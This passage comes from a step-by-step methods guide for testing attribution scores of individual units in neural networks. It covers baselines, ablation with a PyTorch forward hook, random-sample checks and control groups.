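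2. **Look at the output on the baseline.** A baseline that is supposed to represent missing information shouldn't produce a confident answer. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, checked this for a model that judges whether a passage answers a search query. On normal inputs, the probability of "relevant" minus the probability of "not relevant" averaged 1. Replacing all the embeddings with zeros lowered it only to 0.67, while replacing all the tokens with padding lowered it to 0.21. With the zero baseline, complete scores for that difference would account for only a third of it.

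3. **Vary the baseline and the input.** Use at least two baselines that fit the question, along with some paraphrases or similar images. If a unit drops out of the top group when the wording changes, any claim about it should be limited to the original wording. Scoring random halves of the data separately shows how much of the ranking is due to the sample.

4. **Change the highest-scoring units one at a time.** The function below returns the drop in the target when each unit takes its baseline value. It assumes a layer whose output is a single tensor with units or filters in the second dimension, and `base_acts` holds that layer's output on the baseline.

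```python
import torch

def removal_effects(model, layer, x, target, base_acts, units):
    def run(unit=None):
        def hook(module, args, output):
            changed = output.clone()
            if unit is not None:
                changed[:, unit] = base_acts[:, unit]
            return changed
        handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
        try:
            with torch.no_grad():
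                return model(x)[:, target]
        finally:
            handle.remove()

    normal = run()
    return torch.stack([normal - run(u) for u in units])
```

For a convolutional filter, the result should be compared with the sum of the filter's scores over all positions. In most language models the units are in the last dimension, so the indexing has to change to `[..., unit]`. Measuring the effect of restoring each unit from the baseline is also useful, because a large difference between the two effects is a sign that the unit interacts with others.

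5. **Change a random sample of the other units.** Testing only the top of the list can't reveal important units with low scores. If none of 300 randomly chosen units has an effect above the size that matters, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the remaining units do. In a layer of 4,096 units that still leaves room for about 40. Testing 20 top units and 300 others takes 321 forward passes, including the normal run, though for a small model it is often affordable to test the whole layer. In a large language model, the reliability score for attribution patching can help decide which other units to test first.

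6. **Change the top units together and compare them with a control group.** Removing any 20 units may do some damage. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with random components of the same number and type, and for neurons it also makes sense to match how far their activations are from the baseline, so that the control group isn't simply inactive. To claim that the units are specific to a behaviour, measure the effect on an unrelated task too.

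7. **Repeat the important interventions with other replacement values.** Values from several real inputs are a good choice. An effect that changes a lot with the replacement may come from an unusual combination of activations, so report the replacement value along with the effect.
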